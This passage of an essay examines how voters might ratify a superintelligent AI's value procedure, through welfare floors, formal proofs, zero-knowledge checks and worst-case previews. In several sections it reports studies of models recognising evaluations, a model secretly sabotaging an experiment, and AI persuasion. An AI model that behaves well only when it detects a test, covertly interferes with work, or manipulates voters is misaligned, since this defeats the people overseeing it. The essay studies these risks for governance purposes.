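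Yudkowsky's design takes that view quite far. If humanity's future course is unpredictable, CEV is meant to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and self-contradiction grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. He accepts that enough spread could make CEV unworkable. A procedure under which each bloc wins a third of the time would be ideal for keeping voters impartial, but by this standard it should not impose any bloc's values. A random draw is easier to defend when people must choose one of several acceptable outcomes and cannot wait.

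## Can voters ratify guarantees instead of outcomes?

A random draw is easier to accept if every result it could produce is tolerable. Designers could aim for this by asking the public to approve a property guarantee instead of a forecast. The guarantee states that a condition *P*, such as "nobody goes hungry", holds for every seed the program could use and every course of events it could meet. Unlike a series of test runs without violations, it would also cover the seeds that nobody has tried.

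### Proofs, bounds and safeguards

Designers could back a guarantee in three ways, and voters would need to know which one they were getting. One way is to prove that the program cannot break the condition, given a mathematical description of the world. The guarantee is then certain only if that description is accurate.

A statistical bound limits the probability that the program breaks the condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) accepts such bounds as strong guarantees if the true probability cannot exceed the stated one. Bounds from testing are weaker. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under similar conditions. Those conditions may change if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI that remade society would change the conditions it was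 tested under far more than a car does.

A safeguard is a separate system that prevents or repairs violations, such as a compensation fund or a second AI that can shut down the first. If the procedure and the safeguard each fail independently one time in 100, they fail together one time in 10,000. If both rely on the same mistaken idea about human welfare, they could fail together close to one time in 100. The safeguard would also have to stay strong enough to overrule a superintelligence.

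### A floor below the fallback and a floor above it

In the three-bloc example (100, 30 and 30, against a fallback of 50), suppose designers could move benefits between blocs while keeping the total at 160. With a floor of *f*, the two losing blocs get *f* each and the winner gets 160 − 2*f*. A risk-neutral bloc votes yes if it thinks its chance of winning is at least (50 − *f*) / (160 − 3*f*).

| Floor | Outcome | Chance of winning a bloc needs to vote yes | Vote after a full preview |
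|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 30, 30 | 29% | Fails |
| 45 | 70, 45, 45 | 20% | Fails |
| 49 | 62, 49, 49 | 8% | Fails |
| 52 | 56, 52, 52 | None | Passes, all in favour |

With a floor of 45, two blocs still lose 5 each, so they would vote no if they knew their positions. But the floor makes votes behind the veil much less sensitive to hints. The two blocs would still vote yes after a hint that cut their chances from 33% to 28%, which was enough to defeat the procedure without the floor. Cautious voters would also vote yes. Under the square-root rule, they value an equal chance of 70, 45 or 45 as much as a certain 52.7, which is above the fallback and up from 48.8 without the floor.

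A floor of 52 makes the veil unnecessary because every bloc gains, so officials could publish the whole preview without giving anyone a selfish reason to vote no. Voters would also learn something about the procedure's quality, since the average must be above 50 if every bloc gets more than 50. A procedure that yields 60, 60 and 20 could not meet this condition even if its designers redistributed the total. A floor of 45 guarantees only that the average is at least 45, so voters would need to see the average as well.

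Losing blocs gain only 2 under the higher floor, so the guarantee has to be reliable. If the guarantee failed and left everyone with 10, they would lose 40. Once they knew their positions, they would vote yes only if they thought the chance of failure was below about 4.8%.

### When nobody can afford the floor

No floor can lift every bloc above the fallback if the blocs' average is below the fallback. Even when the average is high enough, some benefits may be lost when they are transferred between blocs. To raise two blocs from 30 to 50, the winner has to deliver 40 units, and if it starts at 100, it can give up at most 50 without falling below 50 itself. The floor therefore cannot be met if more than 20% of what the winner gives up is lost in the transfer.

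Some wants also conflict no matter how much wealth there is. If believers care most that everyone shares their faith, and atheists care most that nobody does, they cannot both be satisfied.

Unequal fallbacks cause a different problem. Suppose the three blocs now have 90, 40 and 20. A floor of 52 for everybody could leave the privileged bloc with 56, so it would oppose the procedure. A floor at each person's own fallback would leave nobody worse off, but the AI would have to give that bloc at least 90, however it gained its advantage. Parliament made this kind of payment when it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, giving £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

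These limits would matter less if a superintelligence greatly increased the total. With 600 units to share, a floor of 52 would take up only about a quarter of them.

### Rights, further votes and exits

Most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a guaranteed minimum income, but a ballot could offer other guarantees. One is a floor of rights, which might include a guarantee that nobody goes to prison for their beliefs. The AI would not have to measure well-being, which it could get wrong, and the guarantee would tell believers little about how many of them there will be. However, people can have all their rights and still be miserable.

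Voters could also ratify a guarantee that the AI will take no irreversible step without another vote. This would replace one large decision with a series of smaller ones, which is closer to the long series that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. But by the second vote, people will know who is winning, so two losing blocs could vote to return to the fallback, as they would after a full preview. A guaranteed minimum that is better for each bloc than the fallback would remove their reason to do so.

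Somebody must also decide which steps are irreversible. Killing people or wiping out a species is irreversible. Changing what people believe may be too, and it could decide the further vote in advance. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override an AI in government, and that using this authority must not require abilities they lack. By that standard, the promise fails if only the AI can tell whether a step is irreversible. Waiting can also be irreversible, since patients may die while the public debates a cure.

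A right to leave would let any bloc withdraw and keep its fallback. Nobody would have to measure well-being, because each bloc would judge for itself whether it was better off outside. But bloc A's 100 might depend on land and labour that B and C would take with them. Leavers would also need somewhere to go, and they would be safe there only if the AI chose not to follow. Their children might want to leave the new community, and someone would have to protect that right too.

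### Influence over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg demands that each person have real influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern that person, because of a failure in a parliamentary version of CEV described on Arbital. In that version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI will do. They must bargain as if chance would settle the vote and even a tiny minority might get its way, although the actual vote is not random. Without this rule, a bare majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

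Suppose that a few fanatics sincerely think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. Their delegates will vote for it, since under the rule even a few votes might bring it about. The heretics' delegates can remove this danger only by agreeing to a lesser punishment that the fanatics prefer to a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

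Yudkowsky accepts the criticism in a note on Arbital's page and gives a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. A lottery that gave the other 99% Heaven (worth 1) with probability 0.99 and Hell (worth −100) with probability 0.01 would be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give up the entire future in return for a guarantee of no Hell, an outcome worth 0. The same reasoning counts against a lottery between blocs if any bloc would use its victory to hurt the others.

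Cederborg's remedy is a filter that makes the AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve then has no weight, so their delegates have nothing to threaten him with. A welfare floor would also remove the threat by ruling out the punishment. The filter has the advantage that reviewers could look for it in the program without forecasting anything.

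The filter would need careful wording. A missionary who wants the AI to convert Steve against his will may be sincerely concerned for Steve's well-being. If a wish that nobody should farm animals counts as a preference about farmers, farmers could have the AI disregard it.

Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a judge with a veto would not be an adequate substitute. It considers a judge whom the AI extrapolates from a living person. If the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, the extrapolation may produce something that sees the mistake but feels it has no right to interfere with a human project. The living person does not see the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object because the mistake is part of its goal.

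The same post dismisses relying on ordinary people's approval of an extrapolation procedure, because probably no human understands extrapolation well enough to make an informed choice. This objection applies to ratification in general, but property guarantees partly answer it. Voters who could not follow the procedure might still understand a guarantee that the AI will ignore other people's wishes to hurt them, and they could leave experts to check whether the program satisfies it.

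### Proving a property of the future

Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then gives others checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set the acceptable risk through collective deliberation, and a ratifying vote could be part of that.

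A proof that covers every outcome, unlike a preview, does not require anyone to find out which outcome will occur, so officials would have no forecast to hide from the people who stand to lose.

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things, and that the worst threats from AI are too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can allow for its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a condition proved for *n* steps will hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They also note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model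 at least makes them explicit.

These replies are less reassuring for a permanent decision. If the chance of error is 0.1% a year, the formula gives at least 90% confidence over a century, but only 37% over a thousand years. A model that predicts people accurately may also be too complicated for people to inspect, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest leaving human behaviour open and proving that the condition holds however people behave. This could work for "the AI will never cut off anyone's food supply", but not for "nobody will be lonely", which depends on what other people do.

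Another objection used to be the labour of writing proofs, but AI has largely overcome it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. People do not have to trust the AI that writes such proofs, because a small program checks them and rejects any that are invalid (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

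The library proofs show how narrow a proved property can be. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs with inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but the libraries may still contain other bugs. "Crash" is defined exactly and input files have a maximum size, whereas a proof about rights would need an exact definition of "rights" and a model of society.

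### Checking a forecast without reading it

If designers cannot prove that every outcome meets the condition, they may still be able to show that a hidden forecast meets it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed a similar approach for automated decisions in a law-review article, which they summarised in *accountable algorithms* (2016). Their method lets parts of the system remain secret while the public checks for procedural regularity, which means that decision-makers announce a rule beforehand and apply it consistently.

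It uses two cryptographic tools. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The designers publish a short code calculated from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document but prevents the designers from substituting another one later.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. Ben wants to prove that they differ without telling her which is red. Ann puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ben would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

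Officials could combine these tools in a ratifying vote:

1. The designers publish commitments to the program and to its complete preview.
2. They publish the condition, for example that no bloc gets less than 45.
3. They give a zero-knowledge proof that the preview came from the program and meets the condition.
4. If the vote passes, they prove that the AI is running the same program.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* uses both tools to check a running system, creating public logs which show that every decision followed the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further, with audits that can show secret records comply with secret rules. A ratifying vote could not keep the rules secret, because voters need to know what condition they are approving.

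The main obstacle is computing cost. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that zero-knowledge proofs for the most advanced models need more research, because producing them costs orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times cover only some of each model's operations, on a passage of a few hundred words. A value procedure would need far more computation, although a single vote this important might justify a cost that no business would pay.

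Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not show that the forecast is accurate, so an AI that mistakes smiley faces for happy people would still pass this check.

### Writing "rights" down

Machines can now write the proofs, so the hardest step is to state precisely what they should prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of AI programs that translate mathematics into formal language. Researchers gave one program the false statement that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, so the condition could never apply and the false statement became provable.

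A guarantee of rights could be empty in the same way. "Everyone the AI recognises as a person will keep their freedom" is true if the AI recognises nobody. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the written requirement, and whether the requirement captures what people wanted. Its automatic test for the second question can't detect a definition under which everything counts as acceptable. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that wrote formal statements at graduate level. The checking software accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning.

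Rights are harder to formalise than mathematics because people disagree about their intended meaning. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. Engineers can specify an engine exactly, but there is no formula for a good seat, and correctness is generally harder to define for parts closer to the user. A right to free speech, like a good seat, is hard to define exactly. The people drafting it would have to decide whether an AI that never recommends someone's writing has silenced them, and whether a digital copy of a person also has the right.

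Designers could use a measurable substitute, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them. For example, a comfortable prison would satisfy a floor of 2,500 calories a day, ten square metres of space and access to a doctor. The researchers also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed definitions give different answers. A ballot guide could print some of these cases, such as whether parents may refuse a treatment that would lengthen their child's life. Voters would see what the right covers but learn little about who wins, because the cases are hypothetical.

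Another approach is to choose a condition that is stricter than necessary because it is easier to check. For example, the AI could guarantee that each person keeps at least the income, home and legal protections they had on the day of the vote. This is much more precise than a guarantee of "rights", but it also keeps much of the present in place.

### Do floors freeze present morality?

Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 might have written a floor that protected slave owners' property and did not count slaves as people. If an AI had enforced it permanently, abolition would have been impossible. Floors written today could contain errors that will seem just as obvious in 200 years.

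A comparable guarantee in constitutions is the eternity clause, which forbids any later amendment of certain parts. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and the basic principles of a democratic, federal and social state, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy partly by legal means. In 1861, the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently prevented Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

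The German clause protects each person from other people, while the American one would have protected slave owners' power over slaves. Cederborg's condition distinguishes the two clauses because an owner's wish to keep a slave is a preference about the slave, who would not approve of it. But this works only if the people who write the condition recognise the slave as a person.

Judges can also adapt an eternity clause by interpretation. In 1970, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without the usual right to go to court, reasoning that Article 79(3) protects principles rather than every detail. Such interpretation lets a clause keep up with moral change but can also weaken its protection. An AI that applied a fixed formal definition of "dignity" would preserve any mistake in that definition. If the AI could instead work out for itself what "dignity"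 should mean, the guarantee would depend on the same kind of value procedure it was supposed to restrain.

People can also replace a constitution, including its eternity clauses, and Germany's Basic Law provides for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt. They might have no such option against a superintelligence. Later voters should therefore be able to amend a floor, perhaps after a long delay and with support from every major bloc, although this weakens the guarantee if the AI can influence their votes.

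The list of those protected may need to change more often than the protections, because much of the moral progress since 1800 has consisted of extending existing rights to more people. It could be easier to add someone to the list than to weaken the protections. But people already on the list might resist additions that would leave them worse off. If voters extended the protections to farm animals, livestock farmers could lose a living that they were originally guaranteed.

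## What does showing the worst case do to a vote?

A guarantee protects voters only from harms that its drafters thought of. A worst-case preview can reveal harms they missed. A team of people, or an AI built to oppose the procedure, searches for the worst outcome the procedure could produce, and officials show that outcome to voters. The searchers can vary the random seed, the inputs (such as the order in which the AI considers questions) and the assumptions behind the forecast. Varying the assumptions could expose a mistake that occurs with every seed, such as a wrong idea of happiness.

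### Whose worst case?

The worst outcome for everyone may differ from the worst outcome for any one bloc, and a report on a single bloc might omit the overall worst outcome. The reports in this table are invented.

| Version | What voters might read | What a bloc learns about its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for everyone | "In the worst run, every bloc got 10" | Nothing |
| Worst for any bloc, unnamed | "In the worst run for any bloc, one bloc got 5" | Nothing, if nobody can guess which bloc it was |
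| Worst for each bloc, named | "At worst, A got 100, B got 30 and C got 30" | A always wins, so B and C always lose |

The third report contains only worst results and doesn't name the winner. But if A's worst result is 100, A must have won every run, so B and C will vote no, as they would after a full preview. If the three figures had been equal, the blocs would have learned only that each of them could lose. Officials can't promise to publish the names only when the figures are equal, because voters would take missing names to mean that the figures differ. The searchers can still look for each bloc's worst result separately, as long as officials publish only the lowest figure and leave out details that identify the bloc.

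### Stress tests of AI rulebooks

Nobody has searched an actual value procedure for its worst outcome. The closest research tests constitutions and model specifications, the documents in which AI companies say how their models should behave.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which good principles conflict. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and every answer was scored from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

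Disagreement between models was a good guide to faults in the rules. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Where the five models largely agreed, the judges found a problem with all five answers in 0.7% of cases. Where they disagreed most, the figure was 9.7%. Sometimes the specification contradicted itself. One principle requires a model to assume that users mean well, while others require it to withhold dangerous information, so both helping and refusing can break a rule. Searchers could look for faults in a value procedure the same way, by running several versions of it and checking where the results differ most, without needing to know the right answer.

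*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's specification into 197. An AI agent called Petri then tries, over a long simulated conversation, to get a model to break each one. The violation rate for Anthropic's models fell from 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 2.0% (Sonnet 4.6). For OpenAI's models it fell from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2), and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Better training may explain these gains, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

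*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 everyday prompts. GPT-5 Thinking complied with OpenAI's specification on 89% of them and GPT-4o on 72%. GPT-4o therefore failed on 28% of everyday prompts, but on only 11.7% of a test designed to make it fail. This is probably partly because the two projects count failures differently, since Guo and Wolfe treat any answer that scores below 6 out of 7 as non-compliant. A failure rate on a ballot would mean little unless voters also knew what counted as a failure.

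### When the search finds nothing

A clean search is weaker than a proof. It shows only that these searchers, with these methods and this much time, found nothing. How far it should reassure voters depends on *s*, the chance that the search would have found a flaw if there was one. If voters begin by putting the chance of a flaw at 10%, a clean search should lower it to

0.1 × (1 − *s*) / (0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 0.9)

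This is 5.3% if *s* is 0.5 and 1.1% if *s* is 0.9. The three blocs would accept the procedure in either case, but 1.1% would still be far too high if the flaw meant extinction.

Designers could estimate *s* by planting flaws in copies of the program and counting how many the searchers find. But they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and the stress tests show that a search can easily miss a whole kind. The constitution audit needed a second search method because Petri's long conversations missed some failures that a single question could expose. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models writing the scenarios refused many requests involving biological or chemical danger, so the collection has too few scenarios of that kind. An AI opponent that refuses to describe atrocities would be bad at finding a procedure's worst outcome.

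The AI being examined may also behave differently if it notices the search. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by models in simulated workplaces. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs of one scenario that it might be in an evaluation.

### Why a worst case needs a frequency

Suppose a search of the three-bloc example finds a run that leaves every bloc with 10, which is 43.3 less than the sound-run average of 53.3. Voters would see the same scene whether this happens once in 10,000 runs or once in ten. At one in 10,000, it reduces the procedure's expected value by 0.004, and risk-neutral voters should ignore it. At one in ten, it reduces the expected value by 4.3, to 49, and they should reject the procedure.

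A rare disaster can be reason enough to reject a procedure if it is bad enough. If it happens in one run in 10,000, voters should reject the procedure when they rate the disaster below about −33,000, on the scale where the fallback is worth 50. Some people would rate extinction that low and others would not, so a ballot should give the frequency and let voters judge the severity.

Reporting the frequency also corrects for how many seeds the searchers checked. If a disaster happens on one seed in 10,000, a team that checks 100 random seeds has a 1% chance of finding it, while a team that checks 100,000 is almost certain to. Without the frequency, the same procedure could look safe in one team's report and very dangerous in another's.

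Lynch and colleagues publish both their most striking transcript, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disables an experiment it had objected to, and how often such behaviour occurred. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs, one other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did. They warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models, and that a model may have a low rate only because they did not find the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, twice the rate at which the three blocs would reject a procedure.

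Assumptions are harder to put a number on because reruns cannot show how likely it is that the AI has misunderstood happiness. Somebody has to judge that likelihood, and the ballot should present the number as a judgement.

### How people react to a vivid disaster

Stating a frequency helps only if voters take it into account. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome is and give little thought to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

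| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

This result warrants some caution. Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that people prefer an emotionally appealing prize to a duller one when the chance of getting it is small, but not when it is certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a large project in 2018 found a small effect in the opposite direction. That project weakens the general theory behind both findings, but it doesn't refute the one about shocks because it tested attractive outcomes.

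Sunstein's own experiment points the same way as the shock result, but not conclusively. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average amount rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly, and by 81% if it described the cancer gruesomely. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

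He also cites studies in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared people's reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to outrage them, and to radon, a natural gas that mostly does not. Outrage affected their responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference. The three blocs would reject a sound procedure if they exaggerated the risk of a one-in-10,000 disaster only about 770-fold. Sandman's studies measured perceived threat and intentions, so it is a guess that votes would shift as much.

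A bare number can lead to the opposite mistake. In another study that Sunstein describes, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Voters who read "extinction: one chance in a million" might likewise treat the risk as zero, although that line could be the most important one on the ballot.

Reassurance from officials may do little. When Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting risk estimates from government and industry, they leaned towards the more alarming one, whichever side it came from. Sandman and colleagues had more success when a trusted, neutral source compared the risk with familiar ones. A ballot guide could do this by showing the chance of the disaster on a scale next to, say, the yearly chance of dying in a road accident.

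### Best case and worst case in surgery

Surgeons have tried showing patients the worst case alongside the best and most likely ones. In the best case/worst case method, developed at the University of Wisconsin, the surgeon draws a vertical line for each treatment, including nonsurgical treatment. The top of the line represents the best outcome, the bottom represents the worst, and a mark between them represents the most likely. The surgeon then describes what the patient's life would be like in each case.

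The line for not operating is the part most worth copying on a ballot. Rejecting a procedure has a worst case too, but voters who see only the worst result of accepting will probably compare it with life as it is now. Suppose the fallback in the three-bloc example has a 10% chance of falling from 50 to 10, perhaps because careless people build a dangerous AI in the meantime. Rejecting the procedure then has an expected value of 46. Accepting it has an expected value of 49, even if one run in ten leaves everyone with 10, so voters should accept it.

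The analogy fails in one important way because voting blocs, unlike patients, usually win at each other's expense. The stories on a ballot would therefore have to leave out who wins.

### Moral shock or real error?

Voters who understand the probabilities might still misjudge whether a scene shows a disaster. If Yudkowsky is right that any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, an opponent can always find a scene that looks terrible. Suppose only 1% of the scenes in a sound future would horrify voters. An opponent who looks through 500 independent scenes has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that would. Voters should therefore expect to see a horrifying scene whether or not the procedure is sound, so seeing one is almost no evidence either way.

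A random selection of scenes would be more informative than the worst scene alone, because it would show voters how common horrifying scenes are. In a solar system filled with smiley faces, every scene is horrifying. But a random selection would miss the rare harms that the search is meant to find.

Careful judges would also struggle to tell moral shock from real error. Yudkowsky imagines a Last Judge who has to weigh bereft parents against wise moral philosophy, and admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right. Few others have written about this problem, so the following replies are mostly untested reasoning. The table applies three of them to five scenes.

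| Scene | Does it break a condition agreed beforehand? | Is there a persuasive justification? | Do the people in it object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage, shown in 1800 | Yes, if voters in 1800 wrote the conditions | Yes | No |
| The end of slavery, shown in 1800 | Yes, if the conditions protect slave owners' property | Yes | Former owners do |
| A solar system of smiley faces | Yes | An AI could write one | Nobody is left to object |
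| People shaped to enjoy obeying an AI | Only if someone thought to forbid it | An AI could write one | No |
| Infants who grow into inhuman minds | Only if someone thought to forbid it | Yes | The parents do |

Voters could agree on a list of conditions before the search, and officials would then show only scenes that break one. Opponents could no longer win votes by showing strange customs, but the format would lose its main advantage, which is that it can reveal harms nobody listed.

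Someone must also decide whether a scene breaks a condition. Any two of Zhang and colleagues' three AI judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, parents asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge found nothing false in it, while another ruled that omitting two well-established theories broke the rule on accuracy. The 9.7% figure for the most divisive cases counts only answers in which at least two of the three judges found a problem. When one judge was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%, so an opponent who could choose the judge would rarely have trouble finding a breach to show.

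If the conditions contradict each other, as parts of OpenAI's specification do, even a sound procedure will break one of them. Searchers should therefore check the conditions for contradictions before testing the procedure against them.

Organisers could print a justification next to each scene. A reader in 1800 who recoiled from interracial marriage might have reconsidered after reading a couple's own account of it. But an AI would probably write the justifications, and a good enough writer can defend anything. Organisers could test for this by mixing in invented atrocities with equally polished defences. If voters accepted the invented atrocities as often as the real scenes, the justifications would be worthless as evidence. Some extrapolated wishes may also be at what Yudkowsky calls long distance, where no honest explanation would make sense to a voter. And if Viscusi's finding carries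 over, many voters will believe the alarming scene whatever justification is printed beside it.

Asking the people in the scene whether they object works well for interracial marriage, since the couple plainly do not. It works badly when the procedure has shaped the people who answer. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* imagines a mind called Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Requiring the resulting minds to approve of the procedure favours minds like Dave. It can also exclude minds that understand a flaw in the procedure well enough to object to it. Asking an idealised version of a living person instead is circular, because someone must first choose how to idealise that person, and that choice could contain the same mistake as the procedure.

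The opposite error is also possible. Slave owners objected to abolition, so a rule that treated every objection as a warning would have counted against one of the clearest moral improvements in history. Voters would have to decide whose objections matter, which is part of what they wanted the procedure to work out.

Voters could ask how the people in the scene came to accept their way of life, including whether they had heard the arguments against it and had been free to refuse it or leave. People whom an AI had shaped to enjoy obedience would fail this test. But so would American abolition, because the slave owners gave way after losing a war rather than being persuaded. And a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to bring everyone to whatever opinion it chose, even if they were free to argue, refuse and leave.

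## Can a partial preview be trusted, and can it stay partial?

Voters see only a forecasting system's report of the future, so every format depends on that report being true. A partial preview also has to stay partial. It prevents a fight between winners and losers by leaving out who they are, which works only while nobody can infer their identities.

### An AI that recognises the examination

To preview a value procedure, officials would run it without letting it act. An AI that could tell such a run from the real thing might behave well only in the preview. Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of hundreds of transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three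 companies did better than its predecessors. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. The models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what a deceptive AI would aim for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction if the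 stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. This is a problem for a ratifying vote, because officials would have to tell the public what the preview checks, and the AI could find out too.

One newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, does seem to react to a simple announcement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports that the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Evaluators may also decide they can't give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

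In the earlier calculation, a search that would expose 90% of flaws found none, which lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.1%. But if a flawed AI recognises the preview four times in five, and behaves well each time it recognises it, the preview exposes only 18% of flaws. If the preview then finds no flaws, the chance of one is still 8.4%, which is above the 7.7% at which the three blocs in the earlier example would reject the procedure.

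Officials could have the AI work out its answer once, show voters part of it, and act on that same answer if the vote passes. The preview would then match what officials act on, because the AI would have no second run in which to behave differently. But the full answer would exist before the vote, and somebody could leak it.

### Can voters' own AIs spot manipulation?

A forecasting system can also mislead voters with only true statements, through how it selects and arranges them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well AI can already do this. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policies. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of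 paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This favours a ballot page of fixed length over a chatbot that explains the preview to each voter. But even with those limits, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and the experiments did not test printed pages.

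Voters could have their own AI systems check the report. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. In the clearest case, an attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to mislead the reader most. An equally capable defender can predict that effect just as well, so it can warn the reader or explain the error. By the same argument, a weaker defender may miss the manipulation, and the strongest AI may well belong to whoever wants the procedure approved.

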